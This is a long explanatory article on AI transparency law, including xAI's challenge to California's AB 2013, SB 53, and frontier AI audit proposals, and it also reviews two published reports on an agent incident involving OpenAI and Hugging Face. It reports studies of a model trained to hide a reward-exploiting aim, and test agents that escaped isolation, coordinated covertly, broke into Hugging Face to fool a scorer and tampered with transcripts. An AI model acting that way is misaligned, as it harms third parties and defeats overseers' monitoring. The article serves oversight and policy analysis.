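- Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law that closely fits it. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial interest and a law that advances it without restricting speech too much.
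- The most lenient test comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements. A state can usually require a business to disclose facts that are not controversial if it has a reasonable purpose.

Courts apply the two easier tests to commercial speech. xAI says commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale, and that a company that keeps quiet about its data isn't proposing anything. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took a broader view in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon had ordered drug companies to report the factors behind some of their prices. The majority treated these reports as commercial speech because they gave buyers information about a product on the market. Judge Bea dissented and would have struck down the part of the law on pricing strategy.

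xAI complains that this reasoning has no limit. A state could make Rolex explain its prices, or make a carmaker reveal whether it privately thinks a competitor's car is better, since buyers would like to know. At the hearing on xAI's appeal in November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. There may be no neat answer, but AB 2013 is not a hard case in this respect. It asks what went into a product, and California already requires similar disclosures for cleaning products, cookware and pesticides.

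Some free-speech advocates also support the state. The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should be more lenient with laws that help accurate product information circulate. In its brief, the institute says the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

xAI further argues that lawmakers were worried about biased AI systems, which would make the required disclosures politically controversial. Sokhansanj notes that the law asks nothing about bias or how companies deal with it.

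xAI's last claim is that AB 2013 is too vague to obey. The wording is loose, but this argument weakens xAI's trade-secret claim, because if nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is hard to prove that it requires disclosing a secret. xAI could answer that a company shouldn't have to guess and then be sued if it guesses wrong. The attorney general could solve much of that problem by issuing guidance.

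### Where the lawsuit stands

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

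xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime. Developers still have to publish their summaries.

The Supreme Court could change the law before xAI's case ends. The drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon decision, which the judges in xAI's appeal would normally have to follow. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) says the Ninth Circuit merely applied settled law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposes laws of this kind, reported that on 22 June the Court asked the federal government for its view.

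A narrow win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would mostly affect AB 2013. A broad win on free speech could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to favour California. He also warns that disclosure rules could stop and start unpredictably if companies keep asking courts to suspend them.

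### What the published summaries reveal

California maintains that a summary can inform the public without helping rivals. The summaries companies have posted so far are much stronger evidence that a summary can avoid helping rivals than that it can inform the public.

OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together. It lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and it dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI has posted a summary despite its lawsuit, and it also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Competitors would have guessed nearly all of what the two companies disclosed. Sokhansanj considers Anthropic's summary somewhat less general than OpenAI's.

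These summaries help California in court because, if the state accepts them, xAI will find it hard to argue that complying would reveal a valuable secret. But they undermine the state's other argument, that the law helps people compare AI systems. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Grok learns mainly that both were trained on data from the internet. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings might find a source or date range to follow up, but AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

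Researchers want more disclosure than this. *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (MLex, 2026) reports on a brief arguing that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and overlap with test questions. A broad list of sources can't rule out any of these. Finding overlap, for example, requires comparing the test questions with the data itself.

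The twelve topics also differ in how much disclosing them would help a competitor. Users benefit from knowing when a company stopped collecting data, because the model's answers may be out of date about later events. They may also want to know whether the company trains on their conversations. A rival gains little from either fact. The names of licensed sources and the size of each dataset are more sensitive, because details that would help a copyright owner or a researcher could also help a competitor.

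Confidential disclosure to regulators may work better for the sensitive topics, and Hattingh accepts that it could meet some of the public interest. An illustrator would then have to rely on a regulator to check the information for her work, and AB 2013 doesn't give any regulator that task. The state could still demand more informative answers on the less sensitive topics with little added risk to anyone's trade secrets.

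### SB 53: what companies publish and what they report in private

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

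| What the developer produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A framework explaining how a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks | The public |
| A transparency report on each new frontier model | The public |
| Summaries of a large developer's assessments of the risks from internal deployment | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |

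The transparency report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the public framework must cover risks from models a company uses internally, which may never have a transparency report because the company never releases them.

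Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state may share developers' reports with the governor, lawmakers or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. Journalists can't obtain these reports through California's public-records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

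A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full version for five years. For example, a company could write that it had removed two paragraphs on how it detects attempts to steal its weights because thieves could use that information.

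Because SB 53 allows redaction, a company can keep its secrets and still comply, which makes the law much harder to attack as a taking than AB 2013. But the company first decides what counts as a secret, without needing anyone's approval before publication, and a reader who thinks a redaction is excessive has only the company's description to go on. The attorney general could at least seek the full version in an investigation, since the company keeps it.

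### Whistleblowers instead of auditors

The state may need employees to tell it when a company's public account is wrong. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

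The act's whistleblower rules don't cover outside contractors or an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, although other whistleblower laws may help them. The act also doesn't protect someone for going to a newspaper.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance with the act. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

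Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as a change of strategy after critics attacked the earlier bill's mandates as heavy-handed. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain its approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. To penalise a false statement, the state first has to find out that it is false, and an annual auditor would have been more likely to notice than a reader of the published version.

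New York made a similar choice with its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, but it doesn't require them to hire an independent auditor.

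## A proposal for audits of AI companies, and two experiments that test it

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 ended California's plan for annual audits of AI developers, but researchers kept working on how such audits should be done. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed a detailed scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the scheme.

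The scheme's biggest changes to current practice are that auditors would see far more of a company than outsiders usually do and would eventually stop depending on it for their pay. Nobody has tried the whole scheme, but two earlier experiments are relevant to both changes. One involved a language model with a secret aim, and the other involved polluting factories in India.

### What the auditors would examine

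The proposal defines frontier AI auditing as a thorough outside check of developers' safety and security claims, and an evaluation of how well their systems and practices meet relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The evaluation matters because some claims are too weak to be worth verifying. For example, an auditor would learn almost nothing by confirming a company's claim that it thought about safety before a release.

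The scheme has eight design principles, which amount to the following instructions for auditors:

- Cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
- Judge the company as a whole.
- State how much confidence the conclusion deserves.
- Get deep access, on terms that protect the company's secrets.
- Keep checking as systems change, and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold.
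- Have the right expertise and no stake in the result.
- Choose the methods freely, and record them well enough for another auditor to repeat the work.
- Report clearly what the audit covered, what it left out and why.

The whole-company view differs most from the short model tests of the past few years. An auditor can be right about one system and still give a misleading picture of the company. Suppose an auditor tests a public chatbot and finds it safe. The company may also have a more capable model that only its staff can use, or a version with fewer safeguards for one large customer. A week after the audit, it might connect the chatbot to a new tool or loosen a filter. If thieves copy the weights, they can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

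Auditors would therefore also look at the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of computer use might point to a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews might show that staff routinely skip a review that the written policy requires.

The scheme covers only companies that build frontier models, and mainly those that keep their weights private. It would not apply to an employer that buys a hiring tool built on somebody else's model, so it could not replace laws like New York's.

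### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in depth, and readers can easily mistake a three-week test for proof that a company has no serious problems. The proposal tries to prevent this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are the proposal's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its chain of thought and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
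| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, full safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, all relevant staff, and any system or decision they ask about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
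| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes, and those at AAL-2 can also catch carelessness and selective reporting, but neither level offers much protection against a company determined to lie. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to address deliberate deception.

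*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. When it came out, a few reviews had already reached AAL-1, and it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both dependent on heavy investment starting soon.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and the proposal suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's promises. Some of the necessary technology is still experimental, such as zero-knowledge proofs, with which a company could prove mathematically that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else about the model. According to the proposal, such methods need to become much more efficient before companies can use them at scale.

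The rules on publication would give auditors a stronger position than METR had with OpenAI. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor on whether the summary was fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, they would go to arbitration. A company that refused access without a good reason could expect the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.

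### Two other views of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group for large developers, gives outsiders a smaller part. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats their work as a complement to internal assessment, for use "in appropriate contexts". It describes three uses:

- Outsiders can confirm the developer's work, for example by re-running a test or by asking whether a test of bioweapon skills really measures more than general knowledge of microbes.
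- They can apply methods of their own, including attempts to break the model's safeguards.
- They can supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model far from any danger threshold may need only some targeted confirmation, while a model near a threshold may benefit from independent tests as well. That seems a sensible way to use scarce assessors. But developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how close a model is to a threshold, so a developer that underestimates how close its model is will likely also underestimate its need for outside review.

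The two documents also disagree about how much access assessors should have. The forum would give them the minimum information they need and protect training data and weights, whereas the auditing proposal would open up more of both at each level. The forum's approach limits the damage if an assessor leaks something. It works best when everyone knows in advance what the assessor will need, which is often the case when re-running a test but much less so when looking for a problem that nobody has noticed.

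The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, has different worries. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York's hiring law, which it thinks was probably too narrow to change what employers did.

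The auditing proposal partly addresses this. It calls for audits of the whole company to try to find the most important sources of risk. Its list of risks includes self-harm and emotional dependence as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

There is a real danger that audits will mostly protect companies. The proposal presents a good audit as possible evidence in a company's defence, which is fair if the company really was careful. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have gone further. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, it would have given developers a shield against some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave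 almost everyone worse off.

Miranda Bogen of CDT, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, also argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she wants audits that affect what companies do. METR's review of gpt-oss-120b only partly achieved this, because it improved OpenAI's experiments but did not cover the decision to release the model.

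### Finding a model's secret aim

Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already called for deep access in 2024, before the proposal appeared, arguing that black-box tests were not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who see only outputs can't easily tell why a model gave a particular answer, whereas access to the internals lets them search for bad behaviour more efficiently and look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The researchers based their argument on what was known about each method and did not compare several audits of the same model.

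In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The experimenters first trained the language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it belonged in the dish. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

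Four teams then had three days to investigate the model for worrying behaviour, without knowing its aim or how the experimenters had trained it. Three teams could examine its weights, activations and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not.

Between them, the successful teams tried to provoke odd behaviour, searched the training data for an explanation, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into components that often correspond to recognisable ideas. The training data contained the invented documents about reward models, which largely explained the strange recipes.

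This is encouraging for deep access, but the experiment was very small. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. The three successful teams also had both the model's internals and its training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. And the data contained documents that nearly stated the answer, whereas a real model might pick up a bad aim that nobody had written down.

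The experimenters later found an easier way to uncover the model's secret. They had trained the model not to reveal it when writing as the assistant, but had not done the same for the user's side of a conversation. When they had the model write the user's lines, it often revealed the secret. This method doesn't require access to the weights, although ordinary chat products don't usually allow it. Some of the benefit of deep access may therefore be available with fairly modest permissions.

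Automated auditors have made it possible to run many more trials. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit the same model. The agent found the aim in 13% of single investigations, and pooling the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what an automated auditor could do now.

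*AuditBench*, published by Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. This time the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examined the models' internals helped only in some cases, partly because the agent often failed to make good use of tools that had worked well on their own.

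These experiments don't show that an auditor with more access always finds more. Access to training data and records seems easier to justify than access to weights. The winning teams in the first experiment relied heavily on the data, and OpenAI's accidental scoring of its models' reasoning would have been visible only in its training records. Weights are also what thieves would most like to steal. An AAL-2 audit seems a reasonable compromise if auditors start with records and samples of data, and ask for more when something looks wrong.

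Auditors may also need to hide who they are. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes research from August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. The researchers gave models the same tasks but varied what they told them about the user. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously. The effect was small on average, but auditors would find it hard to detect because the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

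Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. None of the hidden-objective experiments tested this, because the auditors couldn't interview the people who had trained the models. An engineer who knew about the chocolate recipes and was willing to talk could have saved the black-box team three days.

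### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still write a dishonest report. The proposal's example of a company checking its own work is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

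The Boeing case is an argument against self-assessment in particular. Outside auditors don't share managers with the people they check, but they face a milder version of the same problem if the company can replace them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen could have lost both fees if it had produced a critical audit.

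Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* in 2013. The two-year trial covered 473 factories. The control group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. In the other group, which contained about half of the factories, the researchers made four changes:

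- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while the independent teams found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit.

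Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. So the old system's main problem was probably the incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors. But because the researchers made the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than many factories had been paying, and some of the improvement may have come from auditors having enough money to do the measurements properly.

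### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Central payment would be the easiest of the four changes to copy. It could work even with a handful of assessors, because it changes only who pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several possible sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. It would require a payer other than the audited company from AAL-3 upwards. For the lower levels, it calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but does not recommend a particular one, because there was so little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial.

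Companies still had a great deal of control late in the year. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* said that safety claims about AI relied entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected. This slightly overstates the case, since outsiders can test any public model without an invitation, but it fairly describes most work that needs a company's private information. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit assessors and provide funding.

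Small assessors have particular reason to want another source of money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many of them could easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises questions about the firm's independence. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15%. There are few frontier developers, so AI may need a higher limit, as the proposal acknowledges.

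Even if a central fund pays the assessor, a company keeps some influence if it controls access to its models. An assessor that expects to need early access to the next model may soften its criticism of the current one. In Gujarat, an auditor could not lose a factory's business by reporting honestly, because the factory no longer chose the auditor.

Random assignment would be harder to copy, because it needs a pool of assessors who can do roughly the same job. Almost any trained auditor can measure smoke from a chimney, but AI assessors specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so randomly assigning one to do the other's work would not help. The proposal estimated in January 2026 that safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo had about 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute had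 more than 100 technical staff.

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse. Many of the people with the right knowledge also own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. It also suggests training academic researchers for some of the work and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. An independent body could then choose the lead auditor, at random or by rotation, who would find any biologist or security expert the audit needed. This would keep the main benefit of the Gujarat system without treating all assessors as interchangeable.

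Some parts of an AI audit can be re-checked. A second team could repeat a test if it had the same version of the model, the same prompts and the same scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these conditions are often hard to reproduce, and that frontier models can give different answers to the same prompt. The second team would therefore need to run the test many times and compare the averages. Another approach is to give two auditors the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. This may be the only way to re-check a judgement such as "the risk is low".

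The Gujarat auditors could also compare their readings with a legal limit, whereas AI auditors mostly have no such limit to use. The proposal says there are no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI, and that existing laws generally require companies only to have some kind of safety policy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models and that there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them.

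An auditor can still check whether a company followed its own policy, as an AAL-2 audit would. But a company with a strict policy could fail an audit that a company with a vague one would pass, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Fixed rules could instead lead companies to focus on compliance even when the rules no longer matched the risks. The proposal would handle this with lasting general goals and detailed methods that auditors revise as the technology changes.

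The proposal would also set up a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditing after Enron's collapse. This body could write standards, repeat some audits and take away the credentials of auditors who did poor work. Auditors might then be less tempted to please a client, because poor work could lose them all their clients.

Some US politicians want to make outside audits compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Licensing could exclude incompetent firms, but verifiers will still have a reason to be lenient if each developer can choose its own. For now, the commitments are voluntary, including one on independent audits that six companies signed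 at the White House in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

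## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: one event, two investigations

A few weeks before six companies made their White House commitment on independent audits, OpenAI let outsiders investigate a serious accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research published another.

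### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks for measuring how well a model can attack software. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Many of them got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

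Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its network, and on 20 July it found evidence that its agents were responsible. It made this public on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were soon demanding details. OpenAI promised a technical report. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their work along with the findings.

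### The two reports side by side

The outsiders' report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also posted on its own site.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | OpenAI, with advice from outside firms including CrowdStrike, a security company | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research |
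| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, but almost entirely from 7 July |
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Main questions | What happened, why the safeguards failed and what to change | What the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions |
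| Remedies | Changes to isolation, monitoring, training and incident response | None, because the terms excluded them |

While investigating, the team gave OpenAI private reports, which OpenAI used in its own account, so agreement between the two published reports is not always independent confirmation. The team did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside the team's remit.

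### What the outsiders found

About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already revealed the board's existence at a security conference on 5 August, but these figures came from the outside team. The team also reported that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest.

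The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions, and it kept that explanation in its technical report. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers days before the attack, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they needed to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

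OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, includes part of this explanation. It adds that OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its answer. The motive affects which remedies would help. Hiding the solutions better might stop an agent looking for them, but not one that already has the answer and wants to conceal how it got it.

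The team also found that agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, the recorded command was not the one that had run. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, though more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. According to Redwood Research, the agents' written reasoning about this always concerned fooling the automated scorer, not people.

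OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the team. But the team thought that a scorer checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like those the team had. Neither report resolves this, which is a serious gap because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitoring what agents write and do.

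thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a commentary on both reports, was disappointed that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found the outsiders' report far more revealing. Some of that contrast comes from the division of labour, since the outside team had been asked to study the agents' behaviour and OpenAI had to cover everything else. But OpenAI also left out basic facts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that its technical report did not include the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The prompts were one of the outside team's agreed questions.

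### What only OpenAI could report

OpenAI's technical report covers the weeks before the attack, when the company missed several warnings. Agents had begun leaving each other messages by 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

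On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed some of its weaknesses. The leaders handling the response did not understand why the message board mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents kept working on OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

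OpenAI published all of this even though it is embarrassing, which shows that an organisation's account of its own failure can be fairly candid. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but uses "should have" in the blog post. The outside team could not comment on whether OpenAI should have responded earlier, because its terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident.

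Only OpenAI had the training records needed to look for causes. It found that elaborate forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Agents had also increasingly shared data with each other through channels they were not supposed to use. Impossible tasks made this behaviour worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

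OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the reports came out. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

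According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These claims are plausible, but the outside team did not check them because its terms excluded assessing how well safeguards work. OpenAI had also drawn on hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it used to review old records, and monitors tuned to one incident may do worse on the next.

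### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI and the team agreed terms on 29 July, and the team started work on the company's premises that evening. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after the team raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, bringing the total to six days.

For the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it received almost 1,200, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been thinner and had more mistakes.

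METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit tenfold. Refusing a fee removes one of the pressures the auditors in Gujarat faced, but OpenAI still chose its assessors and controlled what they could see.

The team had seven questions to answer. Six closely resembled ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three other subjects from METR's proposal:

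- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour and how to correct it

### What OpenAI could remove

When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, it needed the company's approval to publish. In 2026 OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

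To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some figures about the transcripts and some context on how it had trained and used the main model. For the same reason, it limited word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the team's private report had contained more than a hundred. The team included labelled paraphrases of some of the others.

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which its authors wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report. If OpenAI had cut a major finding and refused to let them describe the cut, they could have used the statement to warn readers without revealing what was removed.

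Readers of the statement have to trust the authors' view of what was important, and information that didn't affect the authors' conclusions might have affected someone else's. The statement also covers only what OpenAI removed from the draft, not evidence the team never received.

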